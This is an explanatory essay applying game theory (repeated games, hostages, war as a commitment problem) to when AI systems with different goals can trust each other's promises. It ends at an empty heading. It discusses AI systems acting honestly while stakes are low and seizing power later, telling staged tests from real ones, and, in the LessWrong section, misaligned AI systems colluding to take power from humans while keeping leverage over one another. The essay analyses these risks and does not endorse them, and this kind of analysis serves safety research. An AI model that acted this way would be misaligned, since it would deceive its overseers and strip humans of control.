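# Credible Commitments Between AI Systems: Continued Interdependence and New Enforcement Mechanisms

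## Why cooperating AI systems may need commitments

A commitment is a promise about one's own future actions. It is credible when others have good reason to expect it to be kept. Economists and political scientists have long studied credible commitments between firms and between states. AI researchers now ask how two AI systems with different goals could rely on each other's promises when no court or government has authority over both.

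For example, one such system, A, might run a group of data centres and want to prove as many theorems as it can, while another, B, might run factories and want to build telescopes. A cannot make new hardware, and B has too little computing power to run its factories well, so neither gets much done alone. They agree to pool all their resources and split the output equally. Both keep the agreement for some years. The joint work then gives A better machines and increasing control of the factories, until A could shut B out and spend the whole output on theorems.

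A may have been sincere when it promised to share. But when the opportunity comes, taking everything would serve A's goal better than sharing, unless something would make A worse off for breaking its promise. B can work this out before it hands over any factories. If it does, it may refuse to pool resources, and both systems would lose what they could have made together.

No AI system has yet been able to take everything another system holds without facing any response, so the claims below about such systems are inferences from game theory and the behaviour of states.

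### The one-shot game

Game theorists model the core of the problem as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. For A and B, cooperating means pooling and sharing resources, and defecting means holding back one's own and taking whatever the other has put in. The numbers below are payoffs, with A's first, and each player prefers higher numbers.

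| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting.

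Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the players in this game already know everything relevant, so better communication or understanding would not change their incentives. A conditional commitment would. If B could bind itself to cooperate if and only if A cooperates, A would get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so A would cooperate. An unconditional commitment by B to cooperate would not work, because A would defect and get 5.

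The story of the theorems and the telescopes differs from the table only in that B decides whether to pool before A decides whether to share. Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last decision. Once B has pooled, A can share and get 3 or seize and get 5, so A seizes. B foresees this and stays out, because it would get 0 by pooling and can get 1 on its own.

B does not need to be certain that A will share. If B cares only about averages and puts the chance that A will share at *p*, pooling gives it 3*p* on average, which is better than 1 whenever *p* is more than one in three. A promise that made B that confident would be enough, but A's word alone gives B no reason to be. A also does worse as a result, getting 1 when it would have had 3 if it could commit itself to sharing.

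So far the game is played once. Most real dealings continue over time, so it matters how much weight each party gives to future payoffs. Economists express this weight as a number between 0 and 1. A system with a weight of 0.9 per year values a payoff of 3 next year at 2.7 today, and a payoff of 3 in ten years at about 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash pointed out that discounting future payoffs at a fixed rate is equivalent to a fixed chance, after every round, that the game ends. He was commenting on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950. A weight of 0.9 can therefore describe an impatient system, or a perfectly patient one that sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the dealings will stop.

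AI systems may cooperate because they fear losing future cooperation, if they value it enough. But once A has seized power, B can no longer refuse to deal with it, so A has no future cooperation to lose. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that a system that plans for the very long term has reason to behave honestly while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do once they are high. Years of kept promises would then be weak evidence that A won't seize power when it can.

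### When the problem is small or absent

The argument above assumes that A and B have different goals. If they were copies of one system with the same goal, such as getting as many theorems proved as possible, no matter who proves them, A's seizure would not set B back. Each would willingly let the other hold everything without a promise.

AI systems can be alike and still have conflicting interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes identical preferences from merely symmetric ones. Two players on a team that wins or loses together rank the outcomes identically. Two players who each want a prize that only one can have are rivals, even though their preferences are symmetric. Similarly, copies of an AI system agree if they all want theorems proved, but they conflict if each wants *itself* to hold the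 data centres. Copies that faithfully serve two competing companies also have conflicting interests, because each takes on those of its own employer.

Systems with a shared goal can still fail if they lack a common convention. Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different driving rules. One learned the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling to the left. In simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Blocking the vehicle benefited neither model, so an announcement from one of them ("I am going left") would have been credible and could have solved the problem.

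The problem also shrinks when goals differ but hardly compete. If B's factories were useless for proving theorems, or hard to capture, A might get less than 3 by seizing them, and sharing would be its best choice even without a promise. Commitments are also of no use when every gain to one side is a loss to the other, because the two sides then have nothing to cooperate about. Such total conflict is probably rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest games, with two players and two options each, into 144 types according to how the players rank the outcomes. In the overwhelming majority, the players have at least some interest in common. Commitments matter between these two extremes, especially where the joint gains are large and one party's share would be very useful to the other.

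### Credibility, terms and hidden information

Cooperation can break down for reasons other than broken promises, and a remedy for one kind of breakdown may do little for another. The standard way of separating these reasons comes from the study of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing explanations for why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misstate them. The second is a commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but one side would have an incentive to go back on it. Fearon also considered a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, but thought it weaker because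 the parties can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another.

Fearon's reasoning also applies to A and B. Suppose the payoffs are shares of a joint product, worth 6 in total under cooperation but only 5 after a seizure, because taking things by force destroys some of them. Once A is able to seize the product, B could still offer A 5 or slightly more and keep the rest, which would leave both at least as well off as a seizure would. But B would keep at most 1, which it could have had by never joining. Renegotiating later may prevent the fight, but only a credible promise made at the start could give B a reason to pool in the first place. Some historians see the same structure in the origins of the First World War, an example that Hammond and colleagues also use. On this hypothesis, Germany feared a rising Russia, and Russia had no way to commit to not exploiting its future strength.

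Agreeing on terms is a separate problem, and parties can fail at it even when they believe each other's promises. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* shows this with two imaginary AI systems, Alice and Bob, that make only fully credible commitments and have no private information in Fearon's sense. Bargaining can still fail because each may commit before it knows what the other has committed to. If Alice locks in a demand for 50% of some resource and Bob locks in 70%, no split satisfies both, and neither can lower its demand because the commitments are binding. Each then does whatever it resolved to do in that event, which may be to fight.

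Hidden information is a different problem from credibility, though the two overlap in practice. B might be unable to tell how soon A will be strong enough to take over, and A would have every reason to name a distant date. Even if A really does value keeping its word, and would share when it could seize, B has no way of knowing this, because a ruthless A would describe itself the same way. Leskelä accordingly defines a system's commitment ability as the extent to which it can bring others to expect what it truly intends to do. Dafoe and colleagues likewise remark that hidden information and credibility problems often occur together, and that solving one can sometimes substitute for solving the other. A's promise can therefore become credible if something either changes what A would gain by breaking it or shows B that A is a system that keeps its promises.

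### Two answers

One answer is to keep the parties dependent on each other. Suppose that the factories run well only when B runs them, and that A could not learn to do the same with any amount of computing power. A would then lose the output it wanted if it shut B out, so it would keep sharing out of self-interest. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, because each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, and nobody has to police it. Leskelä gives the example of lending an expensive camera, which feels safer with a sibling than with a stranger because the siblings will go on dealing with each other. Interdependence requires no new technology, and neither party has to know what the other is thinking. But it lasts only as long as the parties need each other, and in the opening case cooperation itself reduces that need, since every year of joint work brings A closer to managing alone.

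The other answer is to build an enforcement mechanism, meaning a device, institution or design feature that makes breaking a promise impossible, detectable in advance or subject to a penalty. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which alter the incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove an option altogether, as an invading army does when it burns its own boats. Here, a soft device would have to reduce A's payoff from seizing from 5 to below 3. But a system able to seize everything may also be able to seize any deposit it has posted, or overpower whoever is supposed to collect a fine. The mechanism must therefore either stay out of A's reach or take effect before A becomes strong.

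AI systems might be able to make their commitments credible in ways that people cannot. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information it has received, whereas a person cannot forget a secret on demand. Another party could also, in principle, read an AI system's software before agreeing to a deal. This is the basis of a program equilibrium, in which each player lets the others inspect its decision procedure. Other proposals rely on a third system that checks promises, or on a new system that the parties build together to pursue a mixture of their goals. It is unclear how much of this will work. Leskelä doubts that one large and untidy neural network could reliably read another's intentions, and thinks that separately trained systems might even be worse than humans at convincing each other, because humans share an evolutionary history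 that prepared them for it. These tools are also not in use today. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, a theoretical paper on agents that can inspect and bind themselves completely, describes such abilities as "inaccessible to current systems", and Hammond and colleagues write that agents with commitment powers are not yet widespread.

Any device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable, which is why Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use". Their example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay if the attacker can bind itself to restore the files afterwards. A and B could end up in a similar position even if neither were strong enough to seize anything. Suppose A announces that it will wreck the whole joint product unless B accepts 1 and leaves A with 5. B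 can ignore a bare announcement, because A would give up its own 3 by carrying it out. If A can bind itself to carry out the threat, B has to choose between 1 and 0.

Leskelä expects binding threats to be harder to arrange than binding promises, because proving that a commitment is real often takes some effort from the other party, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. The target might refuse to look at the proof. In DiGiovanni's model, a system can do this by closing the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, but he notes that if both systems do so, they may commit to incompatible demands. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which the target can understand without cooperating. These are too crude to express the terms of a complicated trade agreement but well suited to threatening destruction.

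## How mutual dependence makes cooperation pay

A and B may not need binding promises if each expects to lose more than it gains by breaking with the other. Game theorists usually show this with a repeated game, in which each player can punish the other by refusing to cooperate in later rounds. That punishment does not deter a party strong enough to eliminate the other. Dependence can still deter such a party only if winning a conflict would leave it worse off than sharing, or if it would probably lose.

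### Punishment in a repeated game

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above once a year, with no fixed end. Both follow the same rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. If A always cooperates, it gets 3 every year. If A defects, it gets 5 that year and 1 in every later year, because B stops cooperating and A's best response is to defect too.

Let *w* be the weight that A gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, and defecting is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

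*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what A gains by defecting once. The denominator is A's payoff in the year it defects minus its payoff in each year of punishment. When *w* is 0.5, the gain of 2 this year equals the present value of losing 2 in every later year.

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), the economist Lester Telser built a general theory on this comparison. In his theory, a party ends a relationship if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. For a buyer and a seller, the theory gives limits on the prices at which the two would keep trading. Similar limits apply to how A and B can divide their output, since a party with too small a share has little to lose by leaving.

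The length of a round matters as much as patience does. A round is the time between a defection and the response to it. If A has a weight of 0.9 per year, it easily meets the condition when B notices a defection within a year. If B needed seven years to notice, A would in effect be playing seven-year rounds. Its weight on the next round would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48, and it would defect. AI systems that monitored each other closely could therefore sustain cooperation that would fail between equally patient parties with worse information.

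Permanent punishment also hurts the player that carries it out. After one defection both players get 1 forever, so both have a reason to forgive, and a player that expects forgiveness has less reason to fear defecting. Under a milder rule, tit-for-tat, a player copies the other player's previous move. If A defects once against this rule and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. To deter that, *w* has to be at least two in three, so the milder punishment needs a more patient player. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among uncooperative players and survive once established.

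None of this guarantees cooperation, even between very patient players. If each expects the other always to defect, defecting is still the best reply in every round. A known last round can also prevent cooperation, at least in theory. If A and B agreed to play exactly a hundred rounds, neither could punish a defection in the hundredth, so both would defect there. Since both would defect in the hundredth round whatever happened before it, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

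### When the loser cannot punish

The condition *w* ≥ 0.5 applies only if B can hold A to a payoff of 1 after a defection, which B cannot do once A has seized power. A might then get 5 every year, which is better than 3 every year no matter how much weight A gives to the future. A's incentive to seize power depends instead on how likely it is to succeed and how much it could do alone afterwards.

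A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the choice. A and B together produce *Y* each year, and A's share of this is *s*. If A tries to seize power, it succeeds with probability *q* and from then on produces *Z* each year by itself. If it fails, it gets nothing. Leaving aside the cost of fighting, and assuming that A cares only about averages, A does at least as well by sharing when

*sY* ≥ *qZ*.

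The condition no longer depends on the weight given to future payoffs. Both sides are yearly amounts that continue indefinitely, so discounting shrinks them by the same proportion.

Suppose that joint output is 10 and A's share is half, so that A gets 5 a year by sharing.

| A's output alone after a seizure (*Z*) | Expected yearly payoff from seizing | When seizing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4*q* | Never |
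| 8 | 8*q* | When *q* is above 0.625 |
| 10 | 10*q* | When *q* is above 0.5 |

If A could produce only 4 alone, even certain victory would leave it worse off than sharing. If it could produce 10 alone, it could replace everything B contributes, and only the risk of losing would deter it from conflict.

B also has a condition for cooperating, which depends on its share, its chance of success and what it would produce alone. Cooperation holds only if one division of the output satisfies both parties. Suppose each would produce 10 alone after a seizure, and A would win a fight with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, no matter who started it. A then needs at least 8 and B at least 2, so they can agree only if A gets nearly everything. If they depended on each other more, so that each would produce only 6 alone, A would need only 4.8, and B, the weaker party, could get an equal share.

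Mutual dependence can help more when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose that whichever system attacks first wins with probability 0.7. If the winner could produce 10 alone, each system would need a share of 7 to stay peaceful. They have only 10 to divide, not 14, so no agreement is self-enforcing. If the winner could produce only 6 alone, each would need 4.2, and an equal split of 5 would again satisfy both. The two systems could then cooperate even though each knew that a surprise attack would probably succeed.

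### What dependence changes

In this model, dependence can lower *Z*, lower *q* or raise *Y*. Lowering *Z* gives the strongest protection, because once *Z* is below A's share, A's strength no longer matters. If dependence lowers only *q*, it stops working once A becomes confident of winning. Raising *Y* helps only if a seizure would destroy the extra output. If better machines doubled *Y* from 10 to 20 and also doubled *Z* from 8 to 16, seizing would still pay once *q* passed 0.625.

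Economists have modelled a similar choice for governments that could take over a foreign firm's property. In Shotts's *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, a firm decides whether to invest, and the government then either seizes the investment or collects ordinary taxes on the profits. How likely the government is to seize the investment depends partly on the taxes the firm pays, which correspond to *sY*, and partly on the government's ability to operate the assets, which corresponds to *Z*. In the working-paper version, Shotts (2015) concludes that a firm can reduce the government's incentive to seize by how it arranges its finances, supply chain and staff. The governments in his model also care about elections and patronage, which have no counterpart in A's choice.

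Fighting harms the attacker. If an attempted seizure does A lasting damage worth *c* a year, whether A wins or loses, the condition becomes *sY* ≥ *qZ* − *c*. With *Z* at 10 and *c* at 2, A gains from attempting a seizure only if *q* exceeds 0.7, compared with 0.5 if fighting does no damage.

Many losses from fighting happen only once, and for these, A's patience matters again. A single loss of 20 at the time of the attack is equivalent to losing 2 every year for a system with a weight of 0.9 per year. With a weight of 0.99, it is equivalent to losing only 0.2 a year, and seizing is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.52. Patience supports cooperation in the repeated game because a defector gains now and loses later. But it undermines cooperation when a party could bear the losses of a war once and then enjoy the winnings indefinitely. AI systems that plan for the very long term may therefore be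 reliable partners in ordinary trade but dangerous ones once a seizure is possible.

Assuming that a failed attempt leaves A with nothing may make cooperation look safer than it is. If A could retreat to a data centre out of B's reach and produce 2 a year there, then with *Z* at 8 it would gain by attacking once *q* exceeded 0.5, not 0.625. Assumptions about *q* matter just as much. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on AI systems being able to take over the world easily. Without that assumption, a system considering a bid for power faces more complicated trade-offs. The framework concerns takeover from humans, but the point also applies to a bid by one AI system against another, since a *q* well below 1 leaves room for agreement even when *Z* is high.

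The parties can also choose when to pay out A's share. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray (2002) studied a series of agreements between a principal, who can commit only to the current agreement, and an agent, who can break it. He proved that every efficient series eventually reaches the terms that are best for the agent among all efficient, self-enforcing series. This suggests giving A modest terms at first and better ones later, so that A always has future gains to lose by breaking the agreement. The delay works only while the later payments depend on B, since A would not be deterred by the loss of payments it could take by force.

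Dafoe and colleagues mention that linking one game to others can also raise the stakes, as when countries negotiate over many kinds of trade at once under the World Trade Organization. If A and B share factories, power stations and a satellite network, B could respond to a breach in one by withdrawing from all of them. A would then have more to lose from a minor breach, but also more to gain from a successful seizure, unless B's part in each project were hard to replace.

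### Forms of dependence between AI systems

One form of mutual dependence is complementary skills, such as B's knowledge of how to run the factories. Between humans, such knowledge protects its owner fairly well, because a conqueror cannot copy an expert. It protects an AI system less. If A captured the files that make up B's trained model, it could run a copy, and might be able to retrain a copy that refused to work. It could also train a replacement on B's production records. B's skill would therefore lower *Z* only while B could keep its model and data from A, or erase them before losing control.

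Separate control of physical resources is harder to copy. Suppose A's data centres run on electricity from B's power stations. B could cut the supply as soon as a fight began, which lowers *q*. The effect on *Z* depends on the state in which A would capture the stations. If A could take them undamaged and work out how to operate them, it would lose little. B can prevent this by preparing to disable them if it is about to lose. The threat is fairly believable, since B loses nothing by wrecking stations that A is about to take anyway. But B could also use this threat to demand more than its half, and a false alarm could lead B to destroy stations that both of them need.

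A and B could also give each other vetoes. The machines in a shared factory might run only on instructions that both systems had signed, so that A could not turn the factory against B or use it alone afterwards. A veto protects B for only as long as A would need to replace the machines. Suppose that after a seizure A would produce nothing for two years and 10 a year from then on. With a weight of 0.9 per year, A would attack if *q* exceeded about 0.62. With a weight of 0.99, A would lose little by waiting and would attack if *q* exceeded about 0.51. Vetoes also have a drawback in peacetime, because either party can stop production to bargain for a larger share.

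All these forms have to work in both directions. If B would fail without A but A could manage without B, A's only reason to keep the peace is the risk of losing a conflict. The volume of trade between two systems doesn't show how safe either one is, because they can trade heavily even when one side has a high *Z*. Partners outside the relationship may sometimes help. Johns and Wellhausen (2016) argue that firms linked by supply chains protect one another's property from governments.

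A may also be less dependent than it looks. It could buy electricity from B every day while secretly building its own generators. Leskelä raises this kind of problem for irreversible investments, which companies use to commit themselves visibly to a strategy. Such an investment can be easy to understand, but it does not stop an intelligent system from arranging its surroundings beforehand so that it can still defect. B therefore has to know what A could do without the visible assets as well as what A does with them.

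### Hostages

If A does not depend on B enough, it can make itself more dependent. For example, A might redesign its software to run only on chips that B makes. The redesign would be worth little if B were gone, so it would lower A's *Z*. The economist Oliver Williamson studied how firms do this in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He observed that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. Firms make commitments through reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, and threats through one-sided moves against a rival.

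It could also hand over something of value that it will lose if it breaks the agreement. Economists call such an asset a hostage, although it is usually property that the owner gives up willingly. States have used human hostages for the same purpose. According to *The Hannibal Directive and the Dark Politics of Hostages*, pairs of states in China during the Eastern Zhou period (771–256 BC) exchanged "hostage sons", who were usually princes.

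In *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the sociologist Werner Raub worked out when a hostage is enough, using a game in which one player decides whether to trust and the other then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. The moves come in the same order as in the opening story, where B pools its resources and A then shares or seizes them. Raub adds an earlier move in which the second player can post a hostage, and the first player sees whether it does.

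With the payoffs used above, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by seizing. If A has posted a hostage that it values at *K* and will lose if it seizes, seizing gives it only 5 − *K*, so it shares if *K* is more than 2. B can see this and pools. A is willing to post the hostage without being forced to, because B would otherwise stay out and A would get only 1.

Arranging the hostage may reduce A's payoff even if A never loses the hostage, for example because A cannot use the asset in the meantime. A gains 2 from being trusted, so it will refuse if the reduction exceeds 2. Raub also considers accidents in which A loses the hostage though nobody is at fault. Suppose this happens one time in ten and A loses nothing else. A would then expect to get 3 − 0.1*K* by sharing. The hostage would have to be worth more than about 2.2 to A to deter it from seizing, but less than 20 or A would prefer to stay out.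 This range narrows as accidents become more common, and no hostage works if they happen half the time.

The hostage's value to the party holding it also matters. Raub gives the example of a new employee who buys a house near the workplace. Quitting early would mean moving again, so the house binds the employee, but it has no value for the employer. A promise to repay training costs also binds the employee, and it compensates the employer if the employee leaves. Raub cites experiments on the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma that found compensation strongly affects trust and cooperation. But a hostage that is valuable to its holder also tempts the holder to keep it.

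Two AI systems with very different goals should find it easy to choose hostages that the other isn't tempted to keep. A may value its library of proofs highly, while B, which cares only about telescopes, has no use for it. But the library is a poor hostage because A can keep a copy. Something physical, such as a data centre A builds on B's territory, would be better, though B could use it. If both systems post hostages, each risks losing its own by keeping the other's. Raub describes posting hostages on both sides as an obvious remedy when either side might cheat.

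Raub's basic model assumes that A loses the hostage if and only if it abuses B's trust. In practice B, or some device acting for it, has to destroy or keep the hostage if A breaks the agreement, even while A is attacking, and return it if A complies. Suppose A values the hostage at 4 and has an even chance of recovering it during a successful seizure. Its expected loss is then 2, which no longer outweighs the gain. Hostages suit parties that might cheat each other a little, but if A might take everything, a hostage works only if B can destroy it before A can recover it.

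Dafoe and colleagues point out that a good reputation can also serve as collateral, because a party that cheats once damages its standing with everyone it might deal with later. This would discourage A from seizing power only if, after defeating B, A still needed partners who had seen what it did and were free to refuse to work with it.

### Keeping bargaining power after a takeover

Several AI systems might try to take power from humans together and divide the gains. They would then face the same problem as A and B, since the strongest might turn on the others once humans had lost power. One proposal for avoiding this comes from a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. The post is an annotated copy of Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which an AI system ends up controlling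 the world.

Lukas Finnveden suggested in the comments that AI systems with entirely different development histories might all end up with goals their makers did not intend, and might then collude. Tom Davidson doubted that they could trust one another. He argued that systems that were lying and breaking the law to seize power would make less believable promises, much as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. Finnveden replied that he expected the systems to make sure each kept some leverage over the others after humans were defeated, rather than rely on promises. He added that he would think a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone could show that such an arrangement would be very difficult.

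The proposal relies on the systems' capabilities rather than their intentions, so B does not have to know whether A is honest if A would lose by cheating. In the model, this requires *sY* to be at least *qZ* for each system, using the values that will hold after the takeover, which may differ greatly from those before it. For example, B might control a chip factory today only because a company owns it and courts protect the company's title. If the takeover removes the courts, B keeps its bargaining power only if it can hold the factory itself.

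Finnveden did not describe how the systems would build such an arrangement, and neither he nor Davidson cited evidence that it could work. Later in the exchange he addressed a separate question, what might give an AI system lasting power in a deal with humans. His examples were legal rights that humans would be unlikely to reverse and weapons that could do them serious harm. He thought either would be hard to provide without a government's support. After a takeover, no human government would be there to guarantee rights, so AI systems would have to rely on physical control, the ability to do damage, or being hard to replace.

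Whether they would need trust to set this up depends on what they already control. Finnveden thought it plausible that a government would buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units. Those systems would already hold separate forces, so they would not have to hand anything to each other. But separate forces alone would not make them safe partners. If each had an even chance of winning and could produce the full 10 alone, an equal split would only just satisfy both, and even the slightest advantage from striking first would make attacking more attractive than the split. They would be much safer if each also ran something the other needed and could not quickly replace.

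If two AI systems had to build their mutual dependence from scratch, one would have to move first. Suppose A and B plan to give each other control over assets, and the completed arrangement would be worth 10 to each. If B hands over everything at once, and A could gain 12 by keeping it and giving nothing back, A will keep it. If they instead take turns handing over assets worth 2, a party that walks away gains 2 but loses an arrangement worth 10. By Telser's condition, each party then does better by continuing at every step, and neither has to trust the other with more than one instalment.

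B must still judge what A could do without it. If A had a hidden stock of chips and had copied B's methods, A's *Z* would be far higher than B supposed. As in the opening game, B does not need to be certain about this, but B might have far more to lose in a takeover and would then tolerate much less doubt.

Instalments also fail if some assets cannot be divided. Control of the only advanced chip factory, or of most of an army, may pass in a single step. Each intermediate stage, like the finished arrangement, has to satisfy *sY* ≥ *qZ* for both systems. If A could win and manage alone at the halfway point, it would have no reason to hand over the rest.

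## When dependence stops being enough

Mutual dependence can weaken even if A and B keep every promise. A may learn to do B's work. A seizure may come to be worth more than everything the two could still gain by trading. Or A's chance of winning a fight may rise so quickly that B does better by fighting before it falls behind.

### Replacing a partner

A can manage without B even while it runs factories less well than B does. Suppose, as before, that the two produce 10 a year together and split it equally, and that A would be sure to win a fight. A would gain by taking over as soon as it could make more than 5 alone. If it could make only 2 alone at first, and each year closed a tenth of the remaining gap to 10, it would pass 5, half the partnership's output, during the fifth year.

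B could delay a seizure by accepting a smaller share. When A could make 8 alone, a share of 8 would still keep it from attacking, leaving 2 for B. B's share might therefore shrink for years before A had any reason to attack.

How much warning B gets depends on how A replaces it. If A learns by watching, it improves gradually, and B can slow it down by withholding production records or by changing its methods faster than A can learn them. If A steals a copy of B's trained model, the dependence can end suddenly, before B can ask for better terms. A replacement power station takes much longer to build and is harder to hide than a stolen file. When A needs several things from B, it can do without B only once it has replaced all of them. B is therefore safest if A would have to build at least one of them rather than copy it.

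B will usually be learning A's work too. If both become self-sufficient at the same pace, neither gains power over the other, but neither would lose much by getting rid of the other. Only the risks and damage of fighting would then keep them at peace.

### Rising stakes and fewer future dealings

Growing stakes alone do not make cheating more attractive. In the repeated game, A keeps cooperating if its weight on next year's payoffs is at least 0.5. If all payoffs grew by 5% a year, a weight of 0.9 would have the same effect as a weight of 0.945 with constant payoffs, because A would lose larger future gains by cheating today. Cooperation is at risk when growth leads to a prize that A can take only once and can enjoy without a partner.

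This kind of growth strengthens Leskelä's warning that a system may be honest only while the stakes are low. As AI systems compete to expand, each dealing matters more, and wiping out a competitor becomes possible, so each system expects fewer dealings to follow. Fearon compares parties in this position to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The prospect of many more years side by side protects neither of them.

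B can learn little from A's record about what A would do once it could seize. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that B starts out thinking A is equally likely to share or seize at that point. If systems that would share and systems that would seize both keep every small promise, ten years of kept promises leave B's estimate at 50%. If a system that would seize had a 10% chance of breaking a small promise each year, a clean ten-year record would raise B's estimate that A would share to about 74%. But a system that planned to seize would have good reason to avoid such slips.

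B would learn more from seeing how A acts when A believes it could gain a great deal by cheating, but B can seldom arrange such a test safely. A real opportunity exposes B to the loss it fears, and a staged one works only if A cannot tell it is staged.

Leskelä's argument applies best to systems that look far ahead. A system that did not plan ahead might cheat early, which would make its record informative. Some systems might keep commitments because they value doing so, and Leskelä suggests that others could sometimes check this from a system's history. She accepts that repeated dealings may occasionally be the only practical evidence of trustworthiness, even though that evidence is limited.

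### How a shift in power leads to war

A shift in power can cause a fight even when B knows exactly what A wants. Suppose B, the declining party, would win a fight with probability *w* this year but only *w′* in any later year. (The repeated game above used *w* for the weight on next year's payoff, which is *d* here.) A and B divide a fixed output every year, and all present and future output together is worth 1 today. This year's output is worth 1 − *d*, and all later output is worth *d*. Fighting reduces B's payoff by *c*, and the winner keeps all the output from then on.

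If B fights now, it can expect *w* − *c*. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole of this year's output, worth 1 − *d*. Next year A will be stronger and will offer B only as much as B could get by fighting then. That is *w′* − *c* next year, or *d*(*w′* − *c*) today. A could promise more now, but it would have no reason to pay once B was weak. So B fights, even if A gives it everything this year, whenever

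*w* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*w′* − *c*),

which simplifies to

*w* − *d*·*w′* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

Fearon writes the condition in terms of A's chances of winning and measures the cost of war against one period's output, but the two forms are equivalent.

If *d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.5, fighting now is worth 0.4 to B, and this year's output is worth 0.1. Waiting can be worth as much as fighting only if *w′*, B's later chance of winning, is at least about 0.43. If that chance fell to 0.2, waiting would be worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so B would fight now.

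This version assumes that A dictates the terms once it is strong, so A keeps the whole gain from not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses a version in which the declining side, here B, makes the offers. B then has to give A only what A could get by fighting, and B keeps the gain. The table applies both versions to the same example, with fighting also reducing A's payoff by 0.1.

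| Weight on next year (*d*) | Lowest *w′* for peace if A sets the terms | Lowest *w′* for peace if B sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Patience makes peace harder in both cases. For a system with a weight of 0.99, this year's output is only a hundredth of the total, so A can offer B little now to compensate for what B will lose later.

Powell also derives a general rule that covers several models of war, coups and civil conflict. Bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, A and B save 0.2 between them. A could get 0.4 by fighting today. If *w′* were 0.2, A could get 0.7 by fighting next year, which is worth 0.63 today. The shift of 0.23 is larger than the 0.2 saved by not fighting, so B attacks even if B would set the later terms.

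### Gradual and sudden shifts

Peace can survive the same loss of power if the loss is spread over several years. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in five equal steps, and A sets the terms. No single step is large enough to make B fight. To keep the peace, A has to give B 94% of the output in the first year, then 88%, 82%, 76% and 70%. From the sixth year on, B gets 10%. A makes the large early payments because B is still strong enough to be worth buying off. B does not have to trust A to be generous later, since each payment compensates B for the bargaining power it is about to lose. If the whole fall happens in one step, A has only one year's output to compensate B with, which is not enough.

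Payments can also affect the balance of power. B's position weakens as expected if it spends its share on telescopes, but more slowly if it buys chips and defences. Some concessions strengthen the party that receives them, as when a state gives up land that would help its rival attack. Each such concession invites a further demand, but Powell describes another model of Fearon's in which the weaker side makes a long series of them without a fight, as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Peace can fail when a small concession makes the recipient suddenly much stronger, as the surrender of a mountain pass might.

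The jump in the chance of winning needed to cause fighting depends on how destructive fighting is. Powell shows that if a war destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake, only a fairly large jump is sure to cause fighting. If a war destroys a fifth, for example, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.25. Handing over the only factory that makes advanced chips might change the chance of winning that much, but handing over one data centre among hundreds rarely would.

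### Seizure and first strikes

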